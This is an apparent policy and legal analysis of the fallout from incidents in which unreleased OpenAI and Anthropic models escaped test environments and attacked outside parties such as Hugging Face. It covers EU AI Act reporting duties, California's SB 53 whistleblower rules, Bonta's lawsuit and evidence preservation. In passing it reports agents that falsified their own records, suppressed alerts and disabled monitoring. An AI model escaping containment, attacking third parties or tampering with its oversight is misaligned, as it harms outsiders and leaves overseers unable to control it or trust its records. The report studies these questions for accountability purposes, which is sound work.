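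On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

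### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before the company puts it on the market or into service.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because the reporting duty applies to providers of models on the market, whereas this model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. OpenAI has since said that it never planned to release the research prototype mainly responsible for the break-in.

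There is also a good reason for the exemption, since companies may test less thoroughly before release if a regulator can punish them for what they find.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so it describes an accidental escape poorly. The exemption also ends when a model reaches the public, even without a sale. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models or code on sites such as GitHub may become liable under the Act.

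In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude, contrary to Küsters, that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face case. They also conclude that future incidents may not be covered by the reporting duty.

The reporting rules may apply partly because some of the models involved may already have been released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI distinguished it from the "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on the market. Anthropic may have an even weaker case against coverage. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out most of the attacks that Anthropic first found, and if it was already on sale in the EU, Anthropic cannot easily describe those runs as pre-release testing.

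Another argument relies on the Code, in which signatories agree to assess risks and track incidents along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. This helps show what OpenAI and Anthropic accepted. But a voluntary code cannot extend EU legislation, and a prototype that never reaches the market arguably has no lifecycle in the relevant sense.

The Commission's best argument is that the incidents should have led OpenAI and Anthropic to reassess the models they already sell in the EU, which doesn't depend on the status of the prototype. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies sell models with systemic risk in the EU and must keep assessing the dangers of those models. When a closely related model escapes from a test and attacks a third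 party, the company learns something about the models it sells. The Commission could ask whether the company revised its assessments and safeguards in response, without claiming any power over the test itself. The Code supports this approach, because signatories must reconsider their assessments after incidents involving "similar models".

This argument could be used against a company that ignored what an escape revealed, but it would not clearly require anyone to report the escape. The company could also reply that a prototype with its safeguards removed shows little about a product that has them.

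To settle much of this, the Commission would need to establish when each model involved went on sale in the EU, how similar the unreleased models were to the released ones, and what the companies changed afterwards. Timing may also be a problem, because the known attacks on Hugging Face and on Anthropic's victims all took place before 2 August 2026. At the time of the attacks, the duties already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. It would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, or over misleading answers to its requests. If it does impose a fine, the company can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, which would make the final decision on the exemption.

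OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle whether it had to, since a company can report out of caution without accepting that the rules require it.

Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify, through the Code or in guidance, how companies should report incidents from tests before release. He notes that independent accident investigators in aviation examine test flights as well as certified operations. The comparison is a good one because it separates approval from reporting, which the exemption treats together. A company can be free to run a dangerous test without the regulator's approval and still have to report it when the test harms somebody outside the company.

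Until the Commission or a court decides, a safety lead at a company that has signed the Code would do best to recommend reporting any escape that reaches an outsider. An unnecessary report takes some time and causes some embarrassment. If the company stays silent and its reading of the exemption proves wrong, it could face a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, and the safety lead may have to explain why nobody told the AI Office.

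## Safety staff who report outside the company

A safety lead who disagrees with a company's decision not to report an incident can still report it to the authorities on their own. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts gave its staff a strong financial reason not to.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), thought the equity was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

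Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that threatened former employees' equity. Altman signed one of them in April 2023, according to Business Insider. His signature does not prove that he read the clause, but he was accountable for what he signed. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later told a federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

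On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism and to remove the ban from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for "mutual" agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of former employees. Senior staff, who often know the most, are the most likely to have negotiated mutual agreements.

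Ordinary confidentiality agreements still bound staff. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators, and OpenAI replied that its policy protected their right to do so (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). The company published that policy in October. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), lets staff report to any outside authority without telling the company first.

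### What SB 53 protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from using any contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from making certain reports, and from retaliating against an employee who makes one. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

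Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, under the law's usual threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. They may also report a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about safety or a missing incident report. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

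The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so the law also protects someone who turns out to be wrong. Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in is arguable, but an employee who had told the attorney general that it did could probably have shown reasonable cause.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the full text on FindLaw. Every month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. A quarterly report would have come too late for the OpenAI leaders who handled the server intrusion of July 2026, but regular reports make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

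An employee needs only good faith to use this channel. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. SB 53 also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify them.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay their lawyers.

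The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's reporting rules. Any serious deterrent has to come from a lawsuit by the employee, and few people want to sue a former employer in the industry where they hope to work.

### A researcher, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose three people working on the same unreleased model each discover that it can give expert help with a biological weapon. Managers know and intend to release it anyway. As far as anyone can tell, the company has broken no law.

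The first is a safety researcher who tests models for biological dangers. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and she can report a danger to the attorney general even if no law has been broken. California's older whistleblower law would not have protected her for that, because it covers only reports of lawbreaking.

The second is an engineer who builds the chat interface and found the problem in the logs. Assessing such risks is not his job, so SB 53 probably does not protect him if he reports only the danger. The older law protects all employees and now covers breaches of SB 53, but he has to find a legal violation to use it. If the company had promised in its safety framework not to release such a model, he could report the broken promise, though he may never have read the framework.

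The third is a contractor whom the company hired to attack the model to find weaknesses. She may understand the danger better than the engineer does, but neither law protects her, because both cover only employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to do so after losing the work. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either, although developers rely on them to find these problems.

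The line between researchers and engineers is also unclear. The law could be read to cover only specialists in catastrophic risk, or to cover anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A court may eventually settle this, but until then employees have to decide whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

SB 53 does not protect reports of many serious dangers, even when they come from employees it covers. It would not have protected the staff who wanted OpenAI to warn police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, even if it had been in force in 2025. A shooting planned by one person falls short of the law's threshold of 50 victims, and its definition of covered dangers excludes crimes that a human directs. The staff would have had to rely on the older law and show that they were reporting a violation of law, which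 would have been difficult because it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to call the police.

### The late amendments

An earlier version of the bill protected contractors. In September 2025, days before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other listed changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that caused actual harm. Two industry groups opposed the bill, three more wanted further amendments, and Anthropic supported it.

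*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Tech Policy Press calls the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and objects that the law sets no proper time limit for bringing a claim. The Institute for Law & AI says that the threshold of 50 victims has no precedent. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

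Defenders argue that people whose job is to judge these risks are best placed to recognise them, so their reports will be better informed. They can also point out that every employee may report a breach of SB 53, and that California had never before protected someone who reported a danger that broke no law. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the law but makes all of these points and considers it a great improvement on what came before.

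This is a good answer to the charge that the protection is an illusion, but it does not justify leaving out contractors. If safety staff are protected because of their expertise, contractors who do the same work should be protected too. Protecting more people might bring the attorney general more poor reports, but officials can set those aside, and they might also receive good reports that people would otherwise be afraid to send.

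### The European channel and the federal bill

The EU's AI Office has taken reports from a wider group since late November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use the office's channel. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Outsiders can use a separate complaints form, but they must give their names.

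Users of the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool had no protection from retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive until 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the tool's first eight months, they had to rely on anonymity and encryption, a gap in protection that the Commission acknowledged (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

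The contractor in the example would be better protected under the European rules, since she could report a breach of the AI Act without showing that 50 people were in danger. But the model in the example is unreleased, and the Act's exemption for research and testing might mean there was no breach to report. European law may also offer little protection to someone in San Francisco whose American client ends her contract.

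California's attorney general must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so the Institute for Law & AI is slightly too harsh in criticising the state for not guaranteeing anonymity or confidentiality to people who report to it. A safety lead whose evidence only a few people could have seen may need more protection, because the evidence could identify them.

In the rest of the United States, protection depends on a mix of state and federal laws, many of which were not written with AI in mind. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, MeriTalk reported. It would let workers report an AI security or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who faced retaliation could win reinstatement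 and double back pay.

Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. But as of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on it since referring it to a committee the day it was introduced (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Resignations, leaks and open letters

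On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

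Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Huamani instead quoted an earlier statement in which the company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The statement did not address Coxon's argument that competition prevented the company from doing so.

Coxon, whom many people would call a whistleblower, objected to the direction of the whole industry in the statements Huamani reported. He did not describe a hidden incident or a broken rule. SB 53 would have been a poor fit for his complaint because the attorney general cannot do much with a warning that two companies are moving too fast. The law also does not expressly protect public statements, even when the danger is imminent. Coxon was free to criticise the company's strategy, but he could have faced a breach of contract claim if he had published its secrets. Someone with evidence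 of a specific danger can report it to the attorney general first and resign publicly afterwards.

A leak to a journalist is riskier, because the employee usually still works for the company and is sharing information it wants to keep private. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. Yet leaks exposed the exit agreements, and the public first learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. A leak can greatly benefit the public, but the person responsible has almost no legal protection. EU law offers more protection. According to the guidance for European staff in OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect a disclosure to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, the danger is imminent, or an official report would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

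Employees who sign an open letter share the risk of speaking out, but they can rarely include confidential evidence. OpenAI employees helped launch such a letter in June 2024. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the newsletter Platformer, found their charges thin and suggested that the agreements they had signed might have prevented them from saying more. The signatures show that several insiders are worried, but readers have to take the reasons largely on trust.

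### When the complaint is about the person who receives it

Most insiders raise a problem inside the company first, though *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, gives them some reason to be careful. About 75% of people with successful cases at the US financial regulator in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95% of those in its documented retaliation cases. The two groups are not strictly comparable, and much of the 95% reflects how common internal reporting is, but the difference suggests that reporting internally carries some extra risk.

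The risk is greater if the complaint reaches the person it concerns. A safety lead is an obvious person to tell about an unaddressed danger, and SB 53 protects an employee who does so. But that lead may have approved the test or accepted the risk. The lead can reasonably receive the complaint, since the employee may not know who made the decision, but should not judge whether it has merit.

SB 53 addresses only a small part of this problem. It keeps accused officers and directors from seeing the quarterly reports about themselves, but it places no restriction on a safety lead who is neither. It also does not say who must investigate. The Institute for Law & AI warns that staff may also avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

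Under the procedure Anthropic published in December 2025, reports about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Complaints about the officer went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister and, like Kaplan, a co-founder. Anthropic has since improved the procedure by requiring that a board member also receive complaints about the officer.

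The rule still depends on someone recognising that a complaint is about the officer. An employee might report, without accusing anybody, that a Risk Report understated a danger. The officer and the chief executive both approve those reports, so the complaint is in effect about them, but it could easily go to the officer as a routine matter.

OpenAI sends anonymous reports to its Compliance team. For misconduct, the team checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30. OpenAI's policy does not apply these steps to "AI Safety Concerns", which Compliance reviews with subject-matter experts in a process the company says is not a formal investigation. An expert who helped approve a test could therefore advise on a complaint about it. Compliance may pass the concern to the Safety Advisory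 Group or the board's safety committee, but the employee has no stated right to insist on either.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It also found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, no appeal, and no commitment to the monthly and quarterly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may do these things in practice. Staff at other companies often have less information to rely on. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025), and AIWI reported in January that Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

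A better rule would bar anyone who made, approved or advised on the disputed decision from choosing the investigator or closing the case, whether or not the employee accuses them. They should still give evidence, because in a small team they may be the only people who understand the test. If no one else inside the company has the expertise, the company can ask an outside specialist. Safety leads should want this rule too, because it is hard to clear yourself convincingly of a complaint you investigated.

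## California's investigation of OpenAI and the use of internal records

A whistleblower can tell officials where to look, but officials usually need the company's own records to prove anything. Since September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been trying to get such records from OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and accused it of obstructing his inquiry.

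### From an inquiry to a lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. On 30 September he served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena's subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, so the inquiry already went beyond one break-in.

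California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's business and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, as defendants. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. No court has ruled on these allegations.

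At least one passage is loosely worded. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack first but did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI says its own staff connected the attack to its models and contacted Hugging Face.

The lawsuit relies on two bodies of law older than SB 53, so it does not matter that state officials thought the break-in fell below that act's reporting threshold. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under it, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, which will hurt its defense if it had promised constant oversight. But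 a court will look at the exact wording of the promise and ask whether an ordinary reader would have taken it to cover research prototypes.

The other claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. Under this claim, a judge can order the defendant to remove the danger. Courts disagree about how broadly the law applies. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes after finding that the companies had promoted it while knowing it was harmful. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance verdict over opioids. OpenAI can argue that a test it has stopped is no longer a nuisance, but Bonta says the incidents kept happening.

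Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap looks bad, but how much it matters depends on what OpenAI counted as an incident. A company could reasonably have left the other 50 or so out of its blog posts if they involved only agents opening forbidden web pages, but not if they included break-ins. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would settle this.

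Xinhua also reports that Bonta wants a court order ending the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted every misleading communication, the penalty could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The court order may still matter more than the money, because it could give a judge a say in how OpenAI runs its tests.

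OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's technical reports and new safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since Anthropic's models also attacked outsiders, but it is a weak defence. Bonta had also said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

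### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Bonta also has authority over OpenAI because California's attorney general supervises charities and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, he agreed not to object in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the company's value and the right to appoint its directors, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

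Several of the commitments concern safety, and internal records could show whether OpenAI kept them.

| Commitment | What records could show |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' money | Whether directors discussed cost or release dates when they considered the tests |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security | Whether anyone asked the committee about restarting the hacking tests on 7 July |
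| The committee's chair receives whatever safety information the company's board receives | Whether board papers mentioned the warnings of May and June |
| Senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | What they told the office in the summer of 2026 |

These promises are narrow. The rule about considering only the mission binds directors and committee members, so a manager who kept a test running to save computing time would not have broken it. The chair is entitled to what the board sees, which is no help if managers tell the board nothing. The committee may require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, but OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack. The state would do better to rely on the approval right, because the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release.

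According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. It found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time board members, had its own staff. It also noted that OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, but had not done so by September.

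Not For Private Gain also gives an example to support the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" danger level. The group says OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for hacking before making that update. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework and slow down training in the meantime. This was a sensible response, but OpenAI had promised to update the framework first.

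The agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta has now sued, but it sets no fines, and he did not base the November lawsuit on it. His strongest option may be a condition near the end of the agreement, which made his approval depend on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. In theory, he could use that condition to reopen the restructuring. But investors have relied on the restructuring for a year, and he would probably need proof of serious deception to persuade a judge to disturb it.

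### Other states, Congress and Hugging Face

In August 2026, 15 states jointly wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, which was actually in an internal test. The mistake matters because consumer law applies more readily to a released product than to a laboratory accident. Alabama, which had signed the letter, opened its own investigation later that month, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

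When California sued in November, the other state lawsuits Boone described concerned a different problem. At least eight states accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults through ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Altman personally and alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Florida obtains those warnings, they may show how OpenAI treated its safety staff in general, but they would provide little evidence about a hacking test.

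Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force, so a company can ignore it or reply without providing the records. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only if its chair or a majority wants one. By November, a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission were also looking into the incident.

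None of the news reports on California's suit mentions a claim by Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Hugging Face would have an obvious negligence claim. A claim under the federal law against hacking would be weaker, because that law requires intent and no person at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. Hugging Face may also have preferred to cooperate rather than sue. In the summer, OpenAI said that the two companies were conducting a joint forensic investigation, according to City & State PA (2026).

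### Getting the records and using them

Investigators begin with whatever a company has published, which is easy to get, but the company decides what it covers. For example, METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's outside review would leave out most of what OpenAI's staff did.

California law allows the attorney general to subpoena documents and sworn testimony before filing a case, as long as they are relevant to a matter he has authority to investigate. If a company objects that a subpoena is too broad, the attorney general must ask a judge to enforce it. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI sent only public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, he received nothing that employees had written to one another.

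OpenAI can partly defend its response to the September subpoena, because the lawsuit came only 47 days later and large companies often take months to search their files and argue about the scope. But it could have produced the notes from a few known dates, such as 27 June, within days.

Now that there is a lawsuit, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn interviews from the other, within limits set by a judge. The state can also subpoena outsiders. METR, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the maker of the server software have correspondence with OpenAI, so a message missing from OpenAI's files may survive in theirs.

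Investigators also need witnesses, because documents are seldom clear on their own. Not For Private Gain quotes one OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Investigators would want to know which incidents, and who else knew. They can then find further witnesses from the names on messages and calendar invitations. Former staff are often easier to talk to than current ones. For example, investigators could ask OpenAI's head of safety systems about the months before the attack. He announced his departure days before it, although the timing proves nothing by itself.

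Investigators first use these records to build a timeline of who received each piece of information and when. In OpenAI's case, they would want to establish whether the leaders who handled the server intrusion on 5 July had received the 27 June finding and forgotten it, or had never received it. They can then compare the company's public statements with the timeline. A statement that was false when the company made it is a problem even if its author believed it, but it is far worse if the author had the correct information that day.

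Earlier warnings matter because both of California's legal claims are stronger if OpenAI knew of the danger. The lead paint case depended on what the companies knew, and judges setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law consider whether the misconduct was wilful and how long it lasted. A company that received three warnings about the same problem will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable than one that received a single unclear warning.

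The state also needs people who can understand the records it receives. Bonta's office was already expanding its in-house expertise in February through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

### An illustration: the decision of 27 June

The table below illustrates the records that any large company might have of a decision like the one on 27 June not to stop the test. OpenAI has not published its own records of that decision, and it may not have every kind listed.

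| Possible record | Question it would help answer | Innocent reading | Damaging reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert and its severity rating | Was the danger foreseeable? | The tool gave it a low rating, like many harmless alerts | The tool rated it as severe and staff lowered the rating |
| The responders' notes | What did they know? | They believed the agents could not leave the network | They noted that agents might reach the internet |
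| Chat with the team running the test | Why did the test continue? | The team explained the traffic and promised to watch it | The team complained that stopping would delay a release |
| The on-call instructions | Did OpenAI break its own policy? | The instructions left the decision to staff | The instructions required staff to stop the test |
| Handover notes and messages to managers | Did leaders know? | Nobody passed the finding on | A manager read it and later approved the restart |
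| Other alerts from that month | Was this a repeated warning? | Dozens of similar alerts had proved harmless | The late-May team had reported the same behaviour |
| Drafts of the July announcements | Did OpenAI mislead the public? | The authors had not yet found the June alert | The authors deleted a sentence about it |

Several of these records would help one person and hurt another. If nobody passed the finding on, the leaders can say they didn't know, but OpenAI then has to explain why its reporting system failed. If an engineer did warn a manager, the message protects the engineer and exposes the manager and the company. The company's lawyers represent the company, and they normally say so at the start of staff interviews. An employee whose interests differ from the company's may need a separate lawyer.

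Short messages are the easiest to misread, because a reader who knows the outcome will supply the missing context. Someone could write "It's fine, leave it running" after an hour of careful checking or after a glance at a phone. One more sentence giving the reason would have shown which it was, and a good on-call template would include a space for it.

### Reports written for lawyers

Companies can keep some records from investigators through legal privilege. Confidential communications with a lawyer are privileged if their purpose is to get legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer cannot refuse to say what appeared on a screen just because they later described it to a lawyer, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary email does not make it privileged.

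After a serious failure, the most useful document is often an outside expert's report on the cause, so companies try to have their lawyers commission it. This approach failed for Capital One, an American bank, in a federal court in Virginia in 2020. A hacker had taken data on about 106 million of the bank's customers and applicants. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers.

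Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report, but the bank argued that the work-product doctrine protected it. The court ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have needed a very similar one even if nobody had sued. Capital One had also weakened its case by first paying Mandiant with money set aside under their existing contract and classed as a business expense, and by sharing the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The ruling did not expose the lawyers' own advice.

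OpenAI may face the same argument. Its technical report lists CrowdStrike among the "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", wording that supports a claim of privilege. But the report's introduction describes CrowdStrike's tasks as validating key findings and helping to identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. OpenAI would have needed that help whether or not anyone sued. The state could argue that CrowdStrike's analysis was ordinary business, as Mandiant's was.

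OpenAI could still claim privilege. The Virginia ruling does not bind a California state court, which will apply California's own rules and look for the dominant purpose of the communication or the relationship. Nobody has reported that OpenAI had an earlier contract with CrowdStrike for the same work. OpenAI may also have kept work for its engineers separate from work for its lawyers, as many American companies have done since the Capital One case. Privilege would not protect what OpenAI has already published, and it is unlikely to cover METR's review, which was a separate project.

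Privilege would not protect any notes that on-call staff wrote on 27 June, because they would have written them to deal with an alert, weeks before OpenAI had reason to expect a lawsuit. This creates a problem for a safety lead, because frank early notes are the ones a court can most easily obtain, and a company's lawyers may respond by telling staff to write less. If staff comply, the next shift won't have the information it needs.

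### Keeping the evidence

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually do this by issuing a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep certain records and switch off automatic deletion. OpenAI could almost certainly foresee litigation after 20 July, when it learned that its models had probably attacked another company. The case for a duty to preserve evidence was much weaker on 5 July, when OpenAI knew only that its own server had been compromised.

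Those two weeks could matter. If a company deletes chat messages after 30 days, a hold issued on 21 July would save messages from 27 June with six days to spare, but messages from 26 May would have been deleted on 25 June without any wrongdoing. Losing messages from late May would do the most damage because that period's observation is the least understood of OpenAI's three warnings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its actual deletion schedule.

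It is unclear whether one important source, the agents' first message board, still exists. Not For Private Gain writes that OpenAI wiped the board as a side effect of rebuilding its server in early July. OpenAI's technical report records that staff took the old server offline and "preserved its storage". Both can be true if the board was deleted from the working system but survives in the stored copy. The state will presumably ask for that copy.

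Repairing a system quickly can conflict with preserving evidence. Responders want to erase a compromised machine right away because an intruder may still be using it, but an investigator wants an exact copy first. A response plan should specify who makes the copy. In AI incidents, the models may also have tampered with the evidence. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records, and in October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone notes. Evidence may therefore be missing even if every employee obeyed the litigation hold.

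If a company loses evidence it had a duty to keep, a judge can fine it or, in serious cases, let a jury assume the evidence was unfavourable. California does not normally punish routine deletion in good faith, but that protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Deliberately destroying evidence may also be a crime.

### Should the law protect candid reports?

OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 incidents, and the number became one of the main points in his case against the company. Executives at other companies will have noticed, and may now disclose only what the law requires.

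American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes the names before anyone else reads the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports within ten days can also escape a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other recent violations on record, although the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules.

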